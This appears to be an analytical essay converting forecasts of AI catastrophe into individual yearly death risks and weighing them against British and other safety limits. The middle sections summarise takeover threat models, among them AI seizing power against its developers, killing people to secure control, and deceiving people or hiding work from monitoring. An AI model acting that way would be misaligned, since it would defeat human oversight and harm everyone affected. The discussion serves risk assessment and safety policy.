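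The life tables had a larger gap, because recent British deaths include none from a nuclear war. If such a war had a 0.4% chance of starting each year and would kill half the population, it would add about 1 in 500 to everybody's yearly risk, more than the author's figure for AI. AI's share of his risk of dying early would fall from 41% to about 25%, but his yearly risk of dying because of AI would still be close to 1 in 800. This is another reason to compare yearly risks, rather than shares, with the limits.

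### Whether people take precautions

Some estimates describe a world in which nobody makes a special effort to prevent the catastrophe. Others already include the effort that the forecaster expects. To get from the first sort to an overall estimate, let *q* be the chance that people make the effort:

*P* = *q* × *P*(catastrophe with the effort) + (1 − *q*) × *P*(catastrophe without it).

Forecasters rarely give all three numbers. Marcus Williams, for example, reportedly gives a 70% risk within three years without regulation or a slowdown. If governments or companies have an even chance of acting, and action would cut the risk to 10%, the overall probability is 40%, and the annual risk drops from 33% to about 16%. The even chance and the 10% are both guesses, and the result depends on them as much as on Williams's 70%.

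In *The Precipice*, Ord allowed for substantial attempts to reduce the dangers as they grew, and wrote that his estimates would have been much higher if he had assumed "business as usual". He compared his total of 1 in 6 to Russian roulette with one bullet, and said that humanity had been heading towards a game with two. If the same doubling applies to AI, his estimate without those attempts would be 20% over the century, or 1 in 449 per year instead of 1 in 950.

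When an estimate has several conditions, their effects multiply. On the same assumption, the chance of catastrophe would be 40%, or about 1 in 196 per year, if AI arrives and nobody makes a special effort. Quoting the 40% without these two conditions would overstate Ord's yearly risk by a factor of nearly five.

Carlsmith's estimate also accounts for precautions in several of its premises. He gave a 35% chance that his fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, would be false, partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or ban certain systems. He pointed out that people had held back from human cloning for ethical reasons and had built fewer nuclear power stations after well-publicised accidents.

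Setting the fourth and fifth premises to 100% gives a rough idea of how much these corrections matter. This assumes that dangerous systems always do great damage and that the damage always grows until humanity loses power. The total rises from 5% to about 20%, and the annual risk from 1 in 960 to 1 in 223. This exaggerates the effect of human intervention after deployment, because Carlsmith also thought that some systems might be too limited to take over. On the other hand, his third premise already includes some precautions before deployment, such as testing and the fear of legal liability.

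### Risk before and after safeguards

Regulators judge the risk that remains after safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how this works in established safety standards. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, then assesses the risk against them. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses again, and it releases the product only once the remaining risk is acceptable. An AI developer that could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level would have to hold the system back, or recall it if people were already using it.

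By this standard, a "no special effort" estimate is the wrong one to compare with the limits. People judge the risk of a nuclear power station with its containment building and emergency cooling in place. Ignoring AI safeguards would be as artificial as ignoring those, particularly since companies and governments have their own strong reasons to avoid a disaster. Such an estimate is also hard to interpret, because developers already do some safety work and forecasters may disagree about how much of it counts as business as usual.

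But an operator gets credit for a containment building because an inspector can examine the design and check the concrete. Ord's figure includes precautions that nobody has taken yet and perhaps nobody has invented, so it is a reasonable forecast but a poor basis for permission to go ahead. Suppose the yearly risk without new safeguards is 1 in 1,000, and a forecaster expects safeguards to make it twenty times smaller. The forecast is then 1 in 20,000, which is below the upper limit. If a government decides from that number that no new rules are needed, the safeguards may never appear, and the risk will then stay at 1 in 1,000.

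Even safeguards that exist can fail. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety standards rank safeguards by reliability. Designs that remove the danger come first, then guards and protective devices, which can break or be bypassed, and finally instructions, which people may ignore. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should leave a safety margin for safeguards that fail, tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, and improvements to the model after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out.

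A small chance of failure can use up most of the benefit. If the safeguards in the example have a 10% chance of not working at all, the remaining risk is

(0.9 × 1/20 + 0.1 × 1) × 1 in 1,000,

or about 1 in 6,900 per year. The safeguards now reduce the risk about sevenfold instead of twentyfold, and it is back above the upper limit.

The estimate closest to regulatory practice would therefore count the safeguards that are in place, or that a developer is bound to install before release, and allow for their failure. None of the well-known forecasts does quite this. Ord and Carlsmith also count future precautions, so their figures are probably too low for this purpose if those precautions would greatly reduce the risk. The estimates by Saeri and colleagues' experts come closer because they assume no new safeguards, but they are not estimates of deaths.

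The reason an estimate changes also matters. In a later discussion of climate change, Ord distinguished risks that people have lowered, for example by cutting emissions, from risks that turned out to have been lower all along, for example because the climate is less sensitive to emissions than previously thought. If an AI estimate fell from 10% to 5% because developers had found better ways to control their systems, the lower figure would hold only as long as they kept using those methods. No such effort would be needed if the estimate fell because researchers learned that AI systems rarely seek power.

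An estimate that assumes no safeguards is still useful for showing how much safeguards must reduce the risk. If the catastrophe kills everyone, a 20% risk over the century is a 1 in 449 risk of death per year. Safeguards would have to make that about 22 times smaller to reach the upper limit and over 2,200 times smaller to reach the lower one. The effort Ord expected would only halve the risk.

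## From a catastrophe to one person's death

Most of the yearly figures so far equal one person's risk of death only if the catastrophe kills everybody.

### Weighting each catastrophe by its death toll

To remove that assumption, divide the possible catastrophes into kinds that do not overlap. Let *r*₁ be the annual risk of the first kind and *s*₁ the share of people it kills, and so on for the others. Then

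individual risk = *r*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*s*₂ + *r*₃*s*₃ + …

For extinction, *s* is 1. If humanity permanently loses control to machines that leave people alive, *s* may be close to 0, however bad the loss is in other ways. For wars and pandemics, *s* is somewhere in between.

A very slow extinction is an exception. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish completed extinction from the loss of humanity's ability to reproduce. If AI caused only infertility, humanity might die out without anyone now alive dying of it, and *s* would be close to 0 for them. Most extinction forecasts seem to be about a faster extinction.

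The share is also an average over everyone. In a nuclear war, the risk would be above average for someone living beside a military base and below average for an islander far from any target.

### Dividing up a 10% estimate

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, or 1 in 950 per year. The table shows three hypothetical ways to divide those ten percentage points among three outcomes.

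| Forecast | Extinction | Half of humanity dies | Survival without control | Average share killed | Individual risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly deadly | 8.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 points | 90% | 1 in 1,060 |
| Mixed | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | 37.5% | 1 in 2,530 |
| Mostly survivable | 0.4 points | 1 point | 8.6 points | 9% | 1 in 10,600 |

In the mixed forecast, a quarter of the catastrophes kill everyone, a quarter kill half and the rest kill nobody. The average share killed is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, and multiplying this by 1 in 950 gives 1 in 2,530.

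The first and last forecasters agree on the 10% and on its timing, but the individual risks implied by their forecasts differ tenfold and fall on opposite sides of the upper limit. The individual risk is below that limit only if the average share of people killed is under 9.5%. If extinction is the only deadly outcome, it can account for at most 0.95 of the ten percentage points. If catastrophes that kill half of humanity account for one point, extinction can account for at most 0.45.

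So someone who accepts the 10% would have to believe that about nine in ten existential catastrophes would spare almost everyone, not just that people could survive some of them.

A reader raised this problem in reply to the 2022 calculation of a young British man's risk. The reader pointed out that Carlsmith was mainly concerned with disempowerment, and that an estimate of existential catastrophe is hard to convert into an estimate of extinction. The objection is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be. The calculated risk of 1 in 800 per year would stay above the upper limit unless the average catastrophe killed less than about 8% of people.

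An estimate of existential risk can understate deaths as well as overstate them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that survivors of a catastrophe with an extraordinary death toll might be able to rebuild. Such a catastrophe may kill billions without being existential, so the estimate would leave it out.

### How many people an AI takeover would kill

A few people have tried to directly estimate the share killed. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, considers a scenario where AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die and the chance of extinction would be about 25%.

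Greenblatt's main concern is industrial growth. AI systems that expanded their industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, which would kill everyone unless the systems had some reason to prevent it. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough. He puts the chance of at least such a preference at about 85%. After allowing for ways it could fail, he gives a 15% chance of extinction from industrial growth.

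The rest of his 25% comes from takeovers in which killing people helps the AI systems win, and from systems that actively want people dead. In the futures without extinction he still expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and other people's guesses differ. One commenter gave at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about humans even a little, which would make the expected death toll much higher. An earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if the systems had no reason at all to keep people alive, but he thinks this is less likely than the pessimists do.

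Levin, in a reply on LessWrong, argued that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He reasoned that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He compared this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board and only a few kill roughly a third or a half. Levin gave a 29% chance that superintelligent AI leaves no survivors or only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills under 1%. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

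If the yearly risk of takeover is 1 in 950, one person's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 1,900 using Greenblatt's share and about 1 in 1,070 using Levin's. Both risks are far above the upper limit, and they differ by less than a factor of two.

These shares apply only to takeovers by AI systems. A general estimate of existential risk may also include a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, and a dictatorship has reasons to keep its subjects alive.

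Freitas-Groff (2023) found a wider gap between the chance of losing control and the chance of dying. He looked at reference classes, groups of past cases that might resemble advanced AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined them, the average chance of extinction by 2070 was between about 0.03% and 4%, while the average chance of AI controlling the resources humans now hold was between 16% and 26%. Even the lowest figure for AI control is four times the highest figure for extinction. The extinction figures alone convert to a yearly risk of between 1 in 157,000 and 1 in 1,150, a range that extends above and below the upper limit.

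### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether AI could succeed if it tried to cause human extinction. The report did not estimate how likely AI was to try. Its three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

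Michael Vermeer, one of the three, summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team considered three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
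- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to 100%, but AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Heating the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave none, and industry could make that amount, but AI would have to keep the work hidden from international monitoring.

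For any of these to succeed, AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep running after its human maintainers had died. RAND concluded that extinction would be implausible unless somebody or something intended it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The researchers could not rule out the disease scenario. They considered the greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, but it was unclear what part AI would play.

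The obstacles RAND describes are a good reason to lower an estimate of extinction, but they lower individual risk much less. A pathogen that kills 99.99% of people would not cause extinction by RAND's standard, but one person's chance of dying if it spreads is still 99.99%. Many of the obstacles, such as finding isolated communities and operating without human maintainers, come after most people are already dead. Earlier obstacles, such as gaining control of weapons or chemical plants without being noticed, reduce both risks.

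The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objected that an AI that had taken control could have billions of years to kill everyone, and could order some people to kill others. This makes eventual extinction more plausible, but killings a thousand years from now would not raise the risk of death for anyone alive today. RAND's researchers made the related point that survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster because there would be so few of them.

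### Catastrophes that extinction estimates leave out

An estimate of extinction risk leaves out catastrophes that some people survive. Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that AI triggers a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. That adds 1 in 10,000 to the average person's yearly risk of death, which equals the upper limit, but adds nothing to the chance of extinction.

The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Subtracting the median forecasts, which is only approximate, puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of people but not everyone at 1.75% for the superforecasters (2.13% − 0.38%) and 9% for the experts (12% − 3%).

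| Share killed in the catastrophes short of extinction | Superforecasters: individual risk | AI experts: individual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 2,560 |
| 10% | about 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 6,200 | about 1 in 1,000 |

With the smaller catastrophes included, the individual risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts exceeds the upper limit if those catastrophes kill more than about 23% of people on average. This is quite possible, since a catastrophe by definition kills more than 10%.

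These forecasts do not necessarily contradict Levin's view that intermediate death tolls are unlikely, because he was describing superintelligent AI. A pandemic that terrorists designed with AI's help, or a war that AI helped to start, could kill a fifth of humanity without an AI taking over.

The 2026 panel's estimate needs a downward correction instead. Its experts' 1 in 1,440 per year already covers any AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of people, so one person's yearly risk is between 1 in 14,400, if every such catastrophe kills barely a tenth, and 1 in 1,440, if every one kills everybody. The risk exceeds the upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 if these catastrophes kill more than about 14% of people on average.

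Both panels' forecasts still leave out disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. A disaster that killed 1% of people, over 80 million, would need a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year to bring one person's yearly risk of death to the upper limit by itself.

### Age and ordinary risks

An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old face the same yearly risk from an event that kills everyone. Their chances of ever dying in it are different, because the 20-year-old will probably be exposed to it for much longer. At 0.1% per year, the risk over a century is about 9.5%, but someone with 40 years left faces

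1 − 0.999⁴⁰ = 3.9%.

Official life tables give the ordinary yearly risk of death and the average number of years left at each age. The table below uses British data for 2021 to 2023 from the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom*, and American data for 2023 from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. The last column shows the total risk of extinction over the average British person's remaining years, assuming a yearly risk of 0.1%.

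| Person | Ordinary yearly risk, UK | Ordinary yearly risk, US | Average years left, UK | Chance of dying in the extinction event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 20 | 1 in 2,090 | 1 in 810 | 59 | 5.8% |
| Woman of 20 | 1 in 4,260 | 1 in 2,270 | 63 | 6.1% |
| Man of 50 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 195 | 31 | 3.1% |
| Woman of 50 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 330 | 34 | 3.4% |
| Man of 80 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 18 | 8 | 0.8% |
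| Woman of 80 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 24 | 10 | 1.0% |

The British rates are probably slightly out of date. In the Office for National Statistics' *National life tables* for 2022 to 2024, male life expectancy at birth is 79.1 years, up from 78.8 in the edition used here.

A yearly risk of 0.1% is over four times a young British woman's ordinary risk of death, about a quarter of a 50-year-old man's and less than a fiftieth of an 80-year-old man's, so whether it seems large depends on whose ordinary risk it is compared with. The HSE's limits avoid this problem because they are the same at every age.

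Young people are less likely to die of other causes than they were in 1992, so an extra risk at the upper limit now raises their yearly risk of death by a larger percentage. The increase is 21% for a 20-year-old British man, up from 11%, and 43% for a 20-year-old British woman.

If the danger grows over time, young people bear even more of it. Under the 2022 experts' extinction forecasts, which put most of the risk after 2030, a British man who was 20 at the end of 2026 would have about a 2.4% chance of dying in an AI-caused extinction over an average remaining lifetime. For a man of 80, the chance would be about 0.24%. The younger man's chance is about ten times the older man's, compared with about seven times if the yearly risk were constant. The limits on individual risk count both deaths equally, although the younger man would lose about 59 years of life on average and the older man about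 eight.

The official *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) estimates that an insured American worker who turns 20 in 2026 has a 13% chance of dying before normal retirement age (17% for men). Over the 47 years to age 67, a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction adds up to 4.6%, about a third of the 13% risk for all workers. At the upper limit, the total would be about 0.5%.

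## Limits for a single event that kills many people

The two individual limits are the same whether a hazard threatens one village or everybody, but they allow far more deaths when it threatens everybody. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of people exposed gives the *expected deaths* per year, which is the average over a very long period. If all 8.2 billion people now alive run a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected deaths are 820,000 a year. At 1 in a million, they are 8,200.

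These totals are the same whether the deaths are scattered or happen all at once. A pollutant that gave everyone a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 would kill about 820,000 people every year. An extinction event with the same yearly chance would almost certainly not happen this year, but it would kill everyone if it did. Few people would consider these hazards equivalent. In 1992 the HSE noted that people treat lightning as negligible partly because it generally kills only one person at a time. It also noted that people may expect more protection from a hazard with large consequences that nobody could escape.

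The particle collider debate shows how a tiny individual risk can go with a large number of expected deaths. One of the two groups of physicists that Kent criticised had calculated upper bounds on the chance that a collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth during its ten years of operation. The bound was 1 in 100,000 on the most cautious assumptions. That is about 1 in a million per year, the same as the HSE's lower limit, yet Kent pointed out that it allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. The other group's main bound was 500 times smaller and still allowed up to 120. Kent argued that the bounds alone could not show that the collider was safe, though the first group thought that theoretical arguments ruled out a catastrophe anyway.

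### The British criterion and Canvey Island

Regulators often show societal risk on a graph called an *FN-curve*. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis gives *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people and a 1 in 20,000 chance of one that kills 200. At *N* = 10, the curve includes both accidents, so *F* is about 1 in 950. From 11 to 200 deaths, the curve includes only the larger accident, so *F* is 1 in 20,000. Above 200 deaths, *F* is zero.

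To judge the plant, a regulator can draw a *criterion line* on the same graph and call the risk intolerable if any part of the curve lies above the line. The HSE set one point on such a line in 2001, when it said that an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The example plant meets this limit because its frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 20,000 per year.

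The HSE based its criterion on a decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to a group of major industrial installations. Parliament discussed official reports on the danger, and after improvements to the installations, ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances. The limit therefore comes from a political judgment about one place rather than from a general principle about how bad large accidents are.

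The HSE applies the criterion to a "single major industrial activity", which can mean everything one company runs on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It intends the criterion particularly for cases where people have some choice about accepting the hazard, such as whether a chemical works should keep operating beside a housing estate. It warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and both of these are much closer to a chemical accident than human extinction is.

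### Extending the line to everyone alive

The simplest way to extend the criterion is in inverse proportion, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The product of frequency and deaths then stays at

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01,

and the limit for *N* deaths is 0.01 ÷ *N* per year.

| Number of deaths | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 per year |
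| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million per year |
| 820 million, a tenth of humanity | 1 in 82 billion per year |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 820 billion per year |

In every row, the limit allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one a century. If the hazard were extinction, the upper limit on individual risk would allow 82 million times as many, because only the societal limit gets stricter as more people are exposed. For an accident that kills everyone exposed to it, the extended line becomes stricter than the upper individual limit above 100 people, and stricter than the lower individual limit above 10,000.

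All the forecasts of extinction from AI are far above the limit in the bottom row. The 2022 superforecasters' average of 1 in 20,500 per year is 40 million times the limit, and Fodor's 0.0005% by 2120, the lowest estimate described earlier, is about 40,000 times the limit.

These ratios are unreliable because they come from extending the line from 50 deaths to a number 164 million times larger, and over that distance the result depends almost entirely on the line's slope. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations use a steeper line, on which the tolerable frequency falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. A line that steep, drawn from the British point, would put the limit for extinction at about 1 in 130 billion billion per year. If the frequency fell only with the square root of the number of deaths, the limit would be 1 in 64 million. The HSE does not prescribe a slope,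 but refers readers to a separate discussion of ways to extend the criterion to other numbers of deaths.

A comparison with natural hazards also shows how demanding the extended line is. The HSE values FN-curves partly because they let people compare man-made accidents with the natural disasters that society has to live with. In 2022, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0043% for extinction by 2100 from hazards that humans do not cause, or about 1 in 1.8 million per year. A limit of 1 in 820 billion per year would require AI to be 450,000 times less likely to end humanity than those hazards. That is not absurd, since people have a choice about building AI that they do not have about asteroids. But the limit is far stricter than anything ministers considered when they discussed Canvey Island.

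Kent concluded that, to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards, the chance of a global catastrophe could be no higher than about 1 in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. This limit is about 1,200 times stricter than the extended British line, even though it assumes a high tolerance for risk and gives no value to future generations.

People who have faced such a decision have been far more lenient. According to a published interview that Kent cites, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been proved greater than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had invented the number and that it was much too high as an estimate of the risk. But the risk Compton said he would accept in wartime is three billion times the yearly limit that Kent derived.

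### Russell's limit for extinction

Stuart Russell also starts from nuclear safety, but he uses reactor meltdowns. He told Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* that if 1 in 10 million per year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

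Both ends of that range imply the same risk from AI, 1 in 1,000 per year, which is both 100,000 times 1 in 100 million and a million times 1 in a billion. Spreading a 10% chance of extinction evenly over a century gives the same figure, so the December 2025 interview compares one yearly risk with another, at least if Russell had that sort of forecast in mind.

A later version is harder to defend. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He had just mentioned the limit for European reactors and the extinction probabilities that companies and their engineers give, which ranged from 10% to 70%. Dividing probabilities of 10% to 50% by a yearly limit of 1 in 100 million would produce this factor, but it would treat cumulative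 probabilities as the risk in a single year. Spread over a century, 10% and 50% become yearly risks about 105,000 and 690,000 times the same limit, close to the range he gave in December.

The step from meltdown to extinction is the weak part of both versions. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that Russell puts the death toll of the Chernobyl accident at about 4,000. Extinction would kill two million times as many people, but Russell makes the limit for extinction only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. If every meltdown killed 4,000 people, a reactor at his meltdown limit would cause 0.0004 expected deaths a year. To cause no more expected deaths than that, extinction could have a yearly chance of at most 1 in 20 trillion.

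That comparison is unfair to AI because it compares one reactor with all of AI. The world has roughly 440 power reactors. If each just met the limit, together they would cause about 0.18 expected deaths a year, and the matching limit for extinction would be about 1 in 47 billion. That is still 47 times stricter than the stricter end of Russell's range. Most meltdowns would also kill far fewer people than Chernobyl did, which would tighten the limit further.

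On the other hand, Russell's starting figure of 1 in 10 million per year is unusually strict for a meltdown. International guidance for new reactors has set a target of less than 1 in 100,000 per year for severe core damage. British nuclear guidance uses 1 in 10 million as the lower level for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and 1 in 100,000 as the upper level. If Russell had started from 1 in 100,000 and made the limit ten to a hundred times stricter, his limit would have been between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per year. The looser end of that range is the HSE's lower limit for one person.

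The table shows what each proposal would allow if the event were extinction.

| Limit | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Upper individual limit | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Lower individual limit | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| Russell, looser end | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| Russell, stricter end | 1 in a billion | 8.2 |
| British societal criterion, extended | 1 in 820 billion | 0.01 |
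| Kent | 1 in a million billion | 0.000008 |

Russell's numbers make more sense as the minimum safety anyone could reasonably demand. Extinction is worse than a meltdown, so the limit for a meltdown must be too loose for extinction. His conclusion doesn't depend on exactly how much worse extinction is, because a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is already 10,000 times the meltdown limit.

More generally, Stuart Russell proposes a different limit for each kind of harm. He said this in February, without giving numbers, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. An unofficial summary of a January webinar, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), gives two examples: AI systems impersonating humans might be tolerable once a month, and extinction perhaps at 1 in 100 million per year. A criterion line applies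 the same idea to accidents that differ only in the number of deaths.

### Objections to criterion lines

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander (1997) made the best-known case against these lines in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They argued that the lines lead to inconsistent decisions, because the verdict depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it.

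Two imaginary plants illustrate the problem, using the line on which frequency times deaths equals 0.01. The only possible accident at plant A kills 1,000 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 90,000. This is just above the limit of 1 in 100,000, so the plant fails. Plant B can have three kinds of accident:

- 1,000 deaths, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000
- 100 deaths, with a yearly chance of 9 in 100,000
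- 10 deaths, with a yearly chance of 9 in 10,000

Plant B's curve touches the line at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths but never rises above it, so plant B passes. The regulator would close plant A, even though it causes 0.011 expected deaths a year and plant B causes 0.028.

Evans and Verlander preferred to score each size of accident by how bad it is, multiply the score by the accident's frequency, and add up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, *N*, the total is the expected number of deaths. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can use a score that rises faster than *N*. With a score of *N* to the power 1.2, for example, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths, and extinction counts as 96 times its death toll. The regulator has to choose the power openly, whereas the same choice can be hidden in the slope of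 a criterion line.

The HSE noted in 2001 that adding up or comparing such risks may require scores, or weights, that have no generally accepted values. It conceded that FN-curves have drawbacks but defended them as a helpful tool "in the absence of much else", provided people use them sensibly. A line can also serve as a first check rather than a final ranking. Plant B would pass that check, but its operator would still have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and would probably find more to fix than plant A's operator.

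This defence gives a reason to tolerate the inconsistency but doesn't remove it. Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven (2008) showed that fixed acceptance criteria can also violate a looser theory of rational choice that lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. So a regulator cannot justify the lines just by saying that the public is especially averse to disasters.

The objection matters less for extinction alone, because an event that kills everyone has only one size and the test compares one frequency with one limit. The inconsistency returns when the same graph also includes AI-assisted pandemics, wars and industrial accidents. A developer that slightly exceeded the limit for extinction and caused no other deaths would fail, while another that just met the limit at every size would pass.

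People also disagree about whether large accidents deserve extra weight at all. Opponents argue that each victim loses as much in an accident that kills a thousand people as in a car crash, and that money spent on avoiding one large accident could often prevent more deaths elsewhere. Supporters point to harm beyond the deaths, because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and make the public lose trust in an industry. The British criterion, extended in inverse proportion, gives large accidents no extra weight, because it allows the same number of expected deaths at every size, while the steeper Dutch line does give them extra weight.

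### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

The usual reasons for giving large accidents extra weight, such as overwhelmed hospitals and broken communities, are harms to survivors, so they do not apply to extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths needs a different reason, usually the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

Some people argue for preventing extinction without using that reason. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes the thinking of Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who has announced a move into AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That counts only people alive now, with 0.1% meaning a tenth of a percentage point. If 0.1% meant a thousandth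 of a 10% risk, the answer would be about 820,000.

Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for extra weight in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Measured by deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilization that might last for a very long time.

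Counting future people can make the limit stricter by almost any amount, depending on how long humanity would otherwise last. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that rate would otherwise continue for a million years, extinction would prevent 130 trillion lives, about 16,000 times as many as it would end. A limit that counted those lives would have to be stricter than one based on deaths alone by about the same factor. Kent thought that future lives and risk aversion made a respectable case for a bound many orders of magnitude below his 1 in a million billion.

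Sebastian Benthall expresses the same dependence as a formula in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). Risk is the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. For extinction, the exposure could at most be all human life from the event until the Sun burns out. Benthall stresses that other exposures matter too and that the far more likely ones are much more mundane, and he does not conclude that extinction should dominate every decision.

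The main philosophical objection is that a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues along these lines in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). On her view, causing extinction would wrong living people by killing them or making them suffer, but would not wrong people who are never born. The number of deaths would then be roughly the right measure, and a painless extinction through universal, voluntary childlessness need not wrong anybody. Parfit's defenders find that last result hard to accept, since it would mean that little is lost if humanity chooses to end. But if future lives count in full, as they do on their own view, reducing the chance of extinction by a minute amount could justify letting millions of living people die, which is equally hard to accept.

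Public opinion does not clearly favour either side. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. Most did not regard extinction as uniquely bad, but more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. The HSE listed the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations among the concerns that have no agreed weight.

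None of this changes the individual limits, which protect living people. It would change a societal limit, but it could affect the result only for a risk that already met the limit based on deaths alone. If the British criterion is extended in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, such a risk would have a yearly chance of extinction below 1 in 820 billion.

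## Uncertain evidence and expected benefits

Some critics think that forecasts of AI catastrophe do not belong beside engineering estimates, such as how often a chemical plant will explode. Engineers can base that estimate on records of how often valves stick, pumps stop and operators miss alarms, but there are no records of AI systems ending humanity. Others accept the forecasts but object that they leave out the lives AI might save.

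### Judgement and failure data

One reader of the 2022 calculation of a young British man's risk found it misleading to chart the AI figure beside his risk of dying from other causes. The ordinary risk came from life tables, which are based on recent deaths, while the AI figure was a prediction of something that had never happened. The author replied that applying life tables to the next thirty years is also a forecast, since it means assuming that medicine will not improve and that no major war or much worse pandemic will come. He agreed that life tables were more reliable than the AI figure, but saw this as a difference of degree. He added that an uncertain estimate can be too low as well as too high.

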